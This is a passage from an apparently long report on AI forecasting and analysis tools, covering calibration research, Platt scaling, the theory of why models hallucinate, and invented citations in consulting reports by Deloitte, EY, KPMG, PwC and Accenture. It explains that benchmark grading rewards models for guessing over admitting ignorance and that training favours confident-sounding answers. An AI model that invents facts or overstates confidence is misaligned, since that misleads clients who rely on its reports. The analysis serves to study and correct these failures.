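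Overconfidence also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on science, reading, logic and other subjects. On average the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the entrance exam for US law schools, where they got 59% right. On easier science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

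Those subjects differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real chance. The models' average confidence that a guess was within one year was 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real chance was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but it rose less than the real chance did.

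If forecasts follow the same pattern, overconfidence will be worst on the hardest questions. Whether a new conflict will start is probably one of them, since the UNDP's crisis-risk team already considers this beyond what the public models can predict.

Models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated on the lifespan test, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models. They also gave fewer rounded figures (61% were multiples of five, against 91% for the chat models), so an unrounded figure such as 37% is not in itself a sign of false precision. Nel concluded from GPT-5.2's result that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but the confusion over Yes and No distorted that result more than any other, and the evidence from Michael and colleagues is stronger.

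A much larger test, from September 2026, found smaller errors. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gave six models only the text of 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. About half had resolved since mid-2025. On these, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The larger of two older Qwen models roughly matched the base rate, and the smaller did worse.

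Li and colleagues also split the Brier score of Claude Opus into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened, and discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. For the recent questions, the score was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The calibration error of 0.012 means that forecasts were typically off by about 11 percentage points, but eliminating it would improve the score only to 0.181. Without news, the model's bigger weakness was that it often couldn't tell which events were likely, which adjusting its confidence can't fix.

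Newer versions did no better in this test. Opus 4.6 scored slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 scored no better than Sonnet 4.5, even though its training data ran to January 2026 and may have included some of the outcomes.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) evaluated the newest models in any of these tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and forecast each of the 104 matches about a day before kick-off. All four were underconfident, because the results they considered most likely happened more often than they predicted. Their calibration errors ranged from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude.

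These results do not show that newer models have stopped being overconfident. With so few matches, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.08. The four models also chose the same result in 92% of matches, so their results are closer to one test than to four. Favourites also did unusually well. Teams that the betting market gave about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time, so anyone who followed the odds would have looked underconfident. The models' probabilities followed the odds closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and no model beat the market's Brier score.

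### Why models overstate their confidence

One likely cause is the training that turns a raw language model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chatbot. Developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, June 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. The training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the calibration error by 0.131. Presenting the questions in chat format raised the error by another 0.027.

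The six models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, are far smaller than the leading models, and they were tested on exam questions rather than forecasts. Still, comparing a model with its own earlier version gives better evidence about causes than comparing models from different companies.

Human ratings are the main suspected cause of this overconfidence. If people prefer answers that sound sure, a model trained on their ratings will learn to sound sure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research showing that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Other work suggests that the training concentrates probability on the answer people like best and neglects alternatives that might be right. However, the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect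 of human ratings from that of the rest of the training, and Michael and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility.

Models also report higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model identical answers, presented once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. Confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked for it. A user could paste a tool's answer into a new conversation, present it as their own suggestion, and ask how likely it is to be right. This method improved calibration on exam questions, but the researchers didn't test it on forecasts.

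Some overconfidence comes from missing information. A model may have no information that a relevant fact exists, so its stated probabilities can't allow for that fact. This probably matters a lot in forecasting, where the decisive fact may have been reported only last week. Common ways of grading models also reward guessing over answering "I don't know", which helps to explain both overconfidence and invented facts.

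The link between overconfidence and question difficulty may be partly statistical. Confidence is an imperfect guide to accuracy, so it tends to vary less than accuracy does. It will then be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if training does not favour confident answers.

### Why averaged forecasts are often too timid

Most commercial tools report an average of several forecasts, and averages tend to be underconfident. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%. Each then finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises the probability to 70%. The average of their forecasts is 70%, but someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would say 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, giving odds of 49 to 9.

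If both analysts had read the same article, 70% would have been the right combined forecast. The more evidence the separate forecasts share, the less a builder should push their average away from 50%. Agents that search separately, like Bridgewater's, justify a larger push than runs that share the same briefs. But even separate searches often find the same few news stories, so treating ten runs as ten independent sources would produce forecasts that are far too confident.

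The findings that models are overconfident and that systems are underconfident can both be correct, because they concern different kinds of forecast. KalshiBench tested single answers given without access to news, while Bridgewater corrected the average of ten forecasts that used search.

### Platt scaling

The standard correction is Platt scaling, which adjusts the log-odds of a forecast:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = a × ln(p / (1 − p)) + b

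Here p is the original probability and q is the corrected one. If a is greater than 1, forecasts move away from 50%, and if it is less than 1, they move towards 50%. Changing b raises or lowers all forecasts together. Developers usually choose the values of a and b that best fit past forecasts with known outcomes.

The Bridgewater system pushes its forecasts away from 50% using Platt scaling with *a* ≈ 1.73 and *b* = 0. A 70% forecast has log-odds of 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, which converts back to 81%.

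The overconfident tool in the table above needs its forecasts moved toward 50%. Setting a = 0.63 changes the log-odds of its 4% forecasts from −3.18 to −2.00, which is a probability of 12%. The 30% forecasts become 37%, the 70% forecasts become 63% and the 95% forecasts become 86%. The calibration error drops from 0.075 to about 0.015, and the company now buys its hedge. The correction isn't perfect because a single value of a can't fit every group exactly. In the top group, the corrected forecast is 86%, but only 80% of the events happened.

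Adjusting a forecast in the wrong direction can lead to a bad decision. Suppose a tool correctly gives the loss a 12% chance, but its builder applies the outward correction, which moves forecasts away from 50%. The forecast falls to 3%, and the company skips a hedge that it should have bought.

The measured gains are modest but useful. In its review of AI forecasting, Metaculus reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots from two quarterly tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice ones. For comparison, averaging ten runs instead of using one improved the Bridgewater system's score by about 0.004. *Multi Agent Forecasting* found that moving forecasts towards 50% also helped mid-sized models on a set of 483 questions, as much as having several models discuss the questions did. This evidence is weaker because the paper is an undated draft.

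The correction can also change which forecaster scores better in a comparison. Metaculus describes a system that scored 0.0999 on 177 questions, behind the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). Platt scaling improved the system's score to 0.0934, ahead of the crowd's, but nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the system's success.

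More recent evidence on outward pushes is discouraging. When Metaculus surveyed the makers of bots in its spring 2026 tournament, bots that pushed their forecasts outward tended to score lower (correlation −0.30). The survey tested 33 features on about 40 bots, so this could easily be chance. But several makers, in advice to others that Metaculus collected, said they had tried an outward push and dropped it because it seemed to do harm. One had placed 20th with a simple bot in the autumn and fell to about 63rd after adding an outward push and several other features. Another, however, found it valuable to correct the model's answers afterwards. Few of these makers had run controlled tests.

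### Capping and averaging

A cap keeps forecasts within fixed limits, such as 3% and 97%. Its value depends on the scoring rule. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more severely than the Brier score. If a bot gives an event 99.9%, lowering the forecast to 97% worsens its logarithmic score by 0.03 points if the event happens and improves it by 3.4 points if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if forecasts of 99.9% are wrong more than about 0.9% of the time, which would happen if the bot misread one question in a hundred.

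Survey evidence is mixed on whether bots that cap their forecasts score higher. Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers after its autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. Among the winners, it reported a correlation of 0.48 between capping forecasts and scoring higher. In its spring 2026 survey, the correlation was −0.03. The autumn result may have been luck, or the bots may have made fewer large errors by the spring.

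Caps on stated probabilities can also make a tool useless for rare disasters. A $1 million hedge that averts a $100 million loss is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 1%. A tool that never states a probability below 3% will recommend the hedge whatever the evidence.

There is stronger evidence for averaging forecasts. Metaculus reports that in the spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the team of Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The differences among these small teams could have been due to chance. Scores got worse as weaker bots joined beyond the first ten, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

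Averaging forecasts reduces only the errors they don't share. Li and colleagues found that on recent questions, the errors of different Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.53 between Claude and Qwen models. A tool that averages four models from one company may therefore gain little. Adding a model from another company helps only if that model is good enough. The smaller Qwen model's errors were more independent, but it also did worse than predicting the base rate.

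### Why a correction can fail on new questions

Platt scaling assumes that a tool's future errors will resemble its past ones. One reason to doubt this is that the errors can change with the difficulty of the questions. Suppose a vendor fits its correction on mostly easy questions, finds that the tool is underconfident and sets a to 1.73. A customer then asks about the risk of a coup, which is a hard question. The tool's raw forecast is 4%, but such events happen 12% of the time. The correction lowers the forecast to 0.4%, so the tool now understates the risk by a factor of about thirty instead of three.

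The value of b can also be wrong, because it depends on how often past questions resolved Yes. In Nel's sample, 60% of the questions about companies resolved Yes, but only 21% of those about elections did. If a tool tends to miss such differences, a value of b that suits company questions will make its election forecasts too high.

Changing the model can also make an old correction obsolete. Metaculus reports that one maker in the spring tournament switched to Claude Opus 4.6 halfway through and blamed the new model's overconfidence for a poor result. A vendor that replaces its model should refit the correction, but this requires settled questions, which may take months to collect.

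Calibration is especially slow to check for rare events. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives each of 50 events a 4% probability, only about two of them will happen. One more or one fewer changes the observed rate by two percentage points, so the vendor has the least information about the low probabilities that many hedging and insurance decisions depend on.

A vendor can test its correction by fitting it on older questions and applying it to later ones, including questions on a subject left out of the fitting. Buyers should ask for the results of this test, and for the raw forecast alongside the corrected one. If the raw forecast is 12% and the corrected one is 3%, a buyer who skips the hedge because of the lower figure is relying entirely on the correction.

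## Hallucination: invented facts and sources in analysis and consulting reports

Recalibration can correct a forecast's probability, but not the reasons given for it. Those reasons may contain hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as fact. For example, a tool might put the chance that Iran will close the Strait of Hormuz at 35% and give as a reason that a large insurer withdrew its cover last Tuesday. If no insurer did so and no article reported it, the model has hallucinated, whether or not the strait later closes.

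### What counts as a hallucination

A forecast that turns out wrong isn't a hallucination, because a probability such as 35% isn't a claim about something that has already happened. Miscalibration is also different from hallucination, since it is a pattern across many probabilities rather than a fault in a single statement. A tool could invent a source in every answer and still be well calibrated, as long as the inventions didn't shift its probabilities.

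A tool can also accurately repeat a source that is wrong, such as a newspaper article that wrongly reported that the insurer had withdrawn. The user ends up believing something false, as with an invented article, but the remedy is different. Searching for an invented article will show that it doesn't exist, but finding a real article won't reveal its error, because it will match the tool's description.

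Researchers define hallucination differently. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and note that others use the word for any output without a basis in the training data or the prompt. *Innovation* (2026) describes an older mathematical framework that has no separate notion of truth, in which a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia. This definition would include true statements that Wikipedia lacks and exclude errors copied from it. Clients need statements that are both true and traceable, so it makes sense to count any statement that is false or untraceable as a hallucination, unless the model took it faithfully from a source.

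Some cases are harder to classify, such as when a tool cites a real shipping report for the claim that traffic through the strait fell by 40%, but the report contains no such figure. This is a hallucination even if traffic did fall by 40%, because the model invented what the report contains. People also misread sources, so a bad citation does not prove that a model wrote it.

The other hard case is a tool that mistakes an open question for a settled one and answers 99%. If the model wrote that Iran had closed the strait on Tuesday, and nothing it read supported this, it hallucinated, and 99% was a sensible conclusion from an invented fact. If the tool gave no reasons for its 99%, nobody can tell whether it invented an event or was just overconfident. Both errors count as the same kind of miss in a calibration statistic. A correction fitted to such misses would also lower the tool's well-founded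 99% forecasts, and it would leave the invented facts in place.

### Why models invent facts

Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace hallucination to both stages of a model's training. In the first, the model learns to produce text that resembles an enormous collection of documents. Even if every document were accurate, they argue, the model would still make errors, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. They express this as an inequality:

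error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model's probabilities would misclassify a statement in a test where half the statements are valid and half are random errors. The ratio of valid to wrong answers is tiny for a question such as someone's birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration that ordinary training pushes towards zero. If the model would misclassify 10% of statements about birthdays in this test, it will therefore give a wrong date roughly 20% or more of the time when asked for a birthday.

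A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only memorise them and has little chance with those that appear rarely or never in its training data. Models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which appears very often. The theory estimates how many facts are missing from the training data using the number that appear exactly once, because a collection with many one-off facts has probably missed many others. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

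DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew. Three popular chatbots, without web search, each gave a different title for his doctoral dissertation, and none got the title or the year right. The volume and page numbers of an obscure law article are probably more like Kalai's birthday than Einstein's, which would explain why invented details are so common in references.

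In the second stage, developers train the model to be useful and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models for the fact that models still guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64. It ranks higher, even though it made 36 false statements and the first made none. A developer who always picks the highest-scoring version will keep picking the one that guesses.

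Their proposed remedy is to print a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t). A model whose chance of being right is p then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only if p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model is more likely to be right than the threshold requires:

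| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 3, the model that guessed would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44, and the one that abstained when unsure would still score 60.

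Forecasting contests already have a rule of this kind, since the Brier score rewards honest probabilities. But it scores only the probability, so a tool can support a good forecast with an invented article without hurting its score. A strong record on ForecastBench is therefore no evidence that the reasons a tool gives are true.

### Objections to the theory

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading. They don't show how much of today's hallucination the grading causes. Measuring that would take an experiment that changed the grading during training and then counted the hallucinations. The first part of their argument, about facts that follow no pattern, is better supported.

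The scoring rule also works only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. With a threshold of 0.9, a model breaks even if 10% of its answers are wrong. All five models in Nel's test were wrong more than 10% of the time when they were over 90% confident, so they would have lost points by answering.

Unlike a quiz answer, a consulting report may contain hundreds of claims, some far more important than others, and its author can leave a claim out without writing "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework treats a biography with one false date as the same error as one with twenty.

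Other researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program would never hallucinate if it looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and answered "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program would be of little use to a client who wants a view on a new market, so in practice a developer has to choose how many useful answers to give up for each error avoided.

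Search helps because a model that can look up a fact does not have to guess it. But when the search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards guessing. Search also does not prevent a model from misreading or miscounting the material it has.

### How often invented sources reach print

A model's hallucination rate varies by subject, and the same model may be almost perfect on Einstein and usually wrong on Kalai. For someone who relies on written analysis, it is more useful to know how many inventions remain in finished documents. Raconteur reports on a study in The Lancet that found invented references in about one in 176 recent biomedical papers, a rate that had risen twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026. Another study found that 2% of all citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network were invented. This second figure is a share of citations rather than papers, so at that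 rate a paper with 50 references would contain one invented reference on average.

Many more researchers now write with AI models, which could explain the rise even if each model invented less than its predecessor.

Expert review doesn't reliably catch the problem. GPTZero, which sells software that detects AI-written text and invented citations, found invented citations in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that around half of these papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. In the rest, the authors may have written the text themselves and used a model mainly for the references, so even a paper by a competent human author can cite invented sources.

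### Deloitte's reports for governments

In Deloitte's best-documented case, Australia's employment department hired the firm in December 2024 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. In August a welfare academic told the Australian Financial Review about concerns with the report's references, and a journalist there sent the department a list of errors.

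Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations contain the list of questioned references. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages and with exact page numbers. Crawford confirmed that neither book exists, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. A law journal article credited to Carolyn Adams also appeared not to exist. An article by Terry Carney was real but had the wrong title, and the journalist objected that Deloitte had used it to justify a modular software design when Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Further emails from the department show that five days later the journalist also questioned court cases in the report. According to CFO Dive, the report had included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment.

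Deloitte explained what happened in a letter that the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. After finishing the review, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool running GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, for what the firm called publishing tasks. They asked for a shorter summary of a court case. They also supplied a list of sources and draft citations, and asked for help completing the citations according to a style guide. Staff then reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

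An instruction to complete a citation, though it looks clerical, encourages a model to guess any missing details, because an invented title makes the reference look finished and a gap would look like a failure. The theory of Kalai and colleagues predicts hallucinations in this situation, although the letter doesn't show which details were missing from the drafts.

Deloitte repaid about 22% of the contract's price, which was about A$440,000 according to the government procurement notice that CFO Dive cites. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, gives roughly the same price in US dollars. Raconteur mistakenly gives A$440,000 as the refund. The employment department demanded the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax, and its spokesperson later confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000. The finance department gave senators the figure of A$97,587, according to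 the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

The firm and its client also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed the employment department of the cause of the errors. The employment department replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never mentioned AI as the cause, and it asked the firm to correct the record. In October Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised in a letter and accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025).

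Deloitte issued a corrected report in September and maintained that the changes didn't affect its findings. The department agreed that the substance remained valid. That is plausible for the findings that came from analyzing the system's code, but less reassuring for the legal arguments. If a conclusion stays the same after the removal of a book that the report cited on five pages, either other evidence supported the conclusion or it never depended on the book. A reader of the original couldn't tell which, and the five citations would have made the argument look better supported than it was.

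In Deloitte's other, larger case, the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid C$1.6 million for a report with at least four citations to works that don't exist, according to Raconteur. The Independent, a local news outlet, found the false citations, and Deloitte had to correct the report in 2025.

### Marketing papers from EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture

The 2026 cases mostly concern papers that firms publish to attract clients. These papers are free, so there is no fee to refund, but anyone can read them and they carry the same brand as the firms' paid work. GPTZero found all four main cases by scanning consulting firms' public reports automatically and checking the results by hand. It profits from the alarm such findings cause, and it chooses which reports to write about, so its counts don't indicate how common invented sources are across the industry. Journalists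 have confirmed several findings.

EY Canada's case came first, in May 2026. Its 44-page paper on fraud in loyalty schemes, published in late 2025, cited 27 sources. Sixteen don't exist and another four may not, according to Raconteur's account of the investigation. The first instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that almost all the web addresses in the paper were broken or fake. The paper's figures were also inconsistent. It valued all the world's loyalty points at $200 billion on one page and the unused points alone at $200 billion on another. It also put the unused share at 30% to 50%, so the second figure would make the whole market worth at least $400 billion. EY removed the paper, said it was reviewing how the paper came to be published, and told reporters that the paper had no connection to client work, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over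 AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*.

In October 2025, KPMG published a paper on how companies around the world use AI agents to serve customers. Only five of its 45 citations accurately identified a real source, according to the second instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*. Most of the others had altered titles or wrong authors but probably referred to something real. The case studies often had more serious errors. KPMG wrote that a Japanese railway was using AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruption, citing a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI. It also wrote that an Austrian electricity company managed household appliances through AI agents, but the matching press release described the company's investment in a Swedish start-up. The Financial Times verified the errors, and the bank UBS and Swiss Federal Railways denied what KPMG had written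 about them, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. KPMG withdrew the paper.

The third instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in August, covered four PwC Middle East papers from 2024 to 2026. The firm had published them to help its partners win work, according to International Accounting Bulletin. The Financial Times verified these findings too. GPTZero classed only four citations in the papers as invented, and the bigger problem was real sources that didn't support the text. A paper on electric vehicles, for example, said China had 13 million public charging points and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. Thirteen million is about the number of electric cars sold in China since 2010.

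PwC claimed that Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia use "Citizen Pulse", a PwC method for analysing public feedback. None of the pages PwC cited mentions it. GPTZero concluded that PwC had apparently invented both a product and four government customers, though it also found that PwC Australia ran surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023. The name was therefore real, but PwC's claims about what the method does and who uses it are unsupported. Another footnote contained a web address with a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. According to Kundu's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research*, PwC told the Financial Times that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations".

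Accenture is the only one of the four to deny that AI was responsible. Its African business wrote a paper on AI in farming with researchers at IE University in Madrid and published it in November 2025. A year later GPTZero rejected 15 of the paper's 89 sources, according to *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish report by Dagens PS. GPTZero rejected 31 of 245 sources across three documents by Accenture researchers, two of which were not official company publications.

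Some of the errors are easy to confirm. One reference names the East African Journal of Digital Development, which has no entry in two large research databases. The report lists Ghana as 47th in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI, but the index ranks it 141st. Accenture attributed the errors to human mistakes and promised a corrected edition, according to TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*. GPTZero accepts that its analysis doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. A person could have miscopied the ranking, but a citation to a journal that doesn't exist is harder to explain as a slip. Outsiders can't settle the question without the drafts, though the wrong ranking could mislead readers either way.

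Someone outside the firm found the errors in each of the Australian, EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture cases. That may be weak evidence of how well the firms' own checks work, because errors that a firm catches before publication never become public.

### How invented claims spread

A firm that publishes an invented source may have copied it from elsewhere, and others can then cite the firm. EY's paper listed a nonexistent 2022 McKinsey report on the economics of loyalty schemes. GPTZero found the same reference, word for word, in a post published six months earlier on the website of Financial IT, a small British magazine. If EY's staff or their software took the reference from there, EY copied an existing error, and the hallucination probably happened when someone wrote the post.

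The Canberra Times then referred to EY's paper in an article that ran in more than 60 Australian newspapers. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud, all three drew on the paper in their answers.

Trade publications and a large Czech newspaper also covered KPMG's paper, and both ChatGPT and Gemini repeated claims from it. Chatbots repeated unsupported claims from one of PwC's papers too. These cases show that such claims spread, but GPTZero chose the questions put to the chatbots, so the examples don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

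Chatbots find such claims by searching the web, as forecasting tools do, and search engines rank pages from well-known firms highly. The chatbot's summary usually leaves out the footnote, the only part of the page that a careful reader could have tested. A user who checks the chatbot's answer will find a real paper by a real firm that contains the claim, so by the definition above, the chatbot hasn't hallucinated.

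Repetition also makes a claim look better supported than it is. If a forecasting tool finds the same statistic on three websites and treats each as doubling the odds of some outcome, it will multiply the odds by eight. But if all three websites copied the figure from EY, the tool has only one source and should at most double the odds. If EY's figure was invented, the odds should not change. News stories can mislead a tool in the same way, whether a reporter made a mistake or someone planted the story.

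### What citation checks catch and miss

A program can quickly check whether a web address works and whether a title appears in a database. These checks would have caught most of EY's references, Crawford's two books and Accenture's missing journal. They are easy to run on every document, so a firm has little excuse for skipping them.

A person still needs to check the results. GPTZero told Fortune that its citation checker is more than 99% accurate. In its write-up of the KPMG case, GPTZero says the tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but raises more false alarms than that figure suggests, because it flags anything it can't find online. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations are invented and the tool wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 69 citations, of which 49 are genuine. Those 49 are likely to include old books, unpublished reports and dead links.

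A bigger limitation is that a source can exist without supporting the claim. GPTZero judged KPMG's citations on both points, and combining its two sets of verdicts gives this result:

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Number | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
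| Too vague to identify | 12 | not judged | not judged | not judged |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported KPMG's text, compared with six of the 16 that GPTZero called hallucinated. The sample is small and was judged by one company, but it provides no evidence that a correct reference means a correct claim. If KPMG had fixed only the titles and authors, the paper would have passed a citation checker, but at least 14 of its 45 footnotes would still have cited sources that don't fully support the text.

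Many AI tools now attach a link to each claim. This helps readers, who can open the page without searching for it, but the page may not support the claim. PwC cited a working link to the Danish government's public services website for its claim about Denmark, but the site has nothing about Citizen Pulse.

Somebody therefore has to read the sources. At ten minutes each, KPMG's 45 sources would take seven and a half hours and Accenture's 89 about 15 hours. That is little work compared with a contract worth A$440,000, but it may use up much of the time that the AI saved. Making the tool quote the sentence that supports each claim can reduce the work. A program can confirm that the sentence appears in the source, and a person then has to judge only whether it is enough to support the claim. In the Japanese railway example, the press release contained no sentence that could have supported the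 claim.

Some errors have no citation to check. EY gave no source for several of its most doubtful claims, and a reader could find the conflict between the two $200 billion figures only by comparing distant pages. Other errors are in the cited source itself, so checking the citation doesn't reveal them. If an analyst cites KPMG's paper for the railway's AI agents with the right title, a working link and an exact quotation, a reader could find the mistake only by following KPMG's own footnote back to 2019.

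## Training data that is incomplete, outdated or corrupted

Much of what a model draws on comes from its training data, the text or records it learned from before anyone asked it a question, and has no footnote that a reader could try to look up. That data may stop too early, omit events that happened, contain nothing like the event in question, or include text that someone planted. Any of these problems can shift a probability without any sign of it in the answer.

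### Outdated training data

Customers may use a language model for months or years after its training cutoff. Suppose that 18 months after the cutoff, a company asks a model without search whether a country will ban exports of a mineral this year. The chance of a ban is 10% under the government that was in office at the cutoff and 50% under the opposition. If the government has a 2% chance of falling each month, there is a 30% chance that it has fallen since, so the best estimate without any news is 22%. A model that treats the old government as the current one will answer 10%, and the company can't tell from that figure which government the estimate is based on.

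*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) measured how language models' accuracy changes as their training data ages. Its dataset, Daily Oracle, contains 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. One question asked which streaming service would carry the film *The First Omen* by May 2024. Eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered the questions without being given any news. Between the start and end of the period, their average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7%, about the same as tossing a coin. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%.

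Part of that fall occurred because many of the early questions tested memory, not forecasting skill. The models could remember the outcomes of events before their cutoffs. GPT-4, whose cutoff was April 2023, got 66.8% of the multiple-choice questions about 2022 right, but only 51.6% of those about 2024. Dai and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong answers, although a refusal is much less likely to mislead a company than a wrong forecast. Mixtral-8x7B refused 14% to 28% of questions, which helps to explain its score of only 36% on the true-or-false questions for 2024.

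The benchmark records whether an answer was right but not the probability the model assigned to it, so it can't show whether the models' confidence fell along with their accuracy. If it didn't, a model would become more overconfident as it aged, and a vendor would have to keep checking its calibration.

Search only partly makes up for outdated training data. Dai and colleagues gave models the five most relevant articles for each question, cut to 512 words each. Up-to-date articles generally helped, but accuracy still declined on later questions. Articles from before a model's training cutoff sometimes made its answers worse than having no articles. Even when given the article that contained the answer, models reached only about 90% accuracy, and most still did worse on later questions. The researchers suspect that the models' understanding of the language and subjects in the news was outdated,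 and that a few articles could not fix this.

But their search was basic, and the Bridgewater system gained far more from adaptive search on live prediction markets. A buyer should therefore ask for the date of the newest article behind a forecast as well as the model's training cutoff.

The official cutoff can also overstate how up to date a model is. In Daily Oracle, accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, including those with much later cutoffs. Dai and colleagues suggest that common training sets contain more text from before that date than after it, and that since ChatGPT appeared, more websites have blocked the programs that collect such text.

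### Gaps in conflict data

A dense record of past weather has helped forecasts improve. According to a Financial Times column summarised by AI Directory, the best AI-supported seven-day forecasts are now as good as three-day forecasts were in 1980, thanks to better sensors, more data and more computing power. Weather forecasters can also learn from a new outcome every day.

Wars and regime changes are much rarer. Naik reports that a Verisk model launched in October 2023 had correctly predicted six of the seven government collapses since then. If governments had collapsed at the same rate throughout the 28 years of data behind the firm's war index, that data would contain only about 70 collapses worldwide. Naik doesn't report how many collapses the model predicted that didn't happen. If it flagged 60 countries, including those six, nine in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

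Many events also go unrecorded. Katayoun Kishi, ACLED's chief data scientist, told The Economist that the best predictor of conflict is past conflict, and that CAST works well where good data exist. A model that relies on past conflict will underestimate the risk where observers miss much of the violence:

estimated base rate = true rate × share of events recorded

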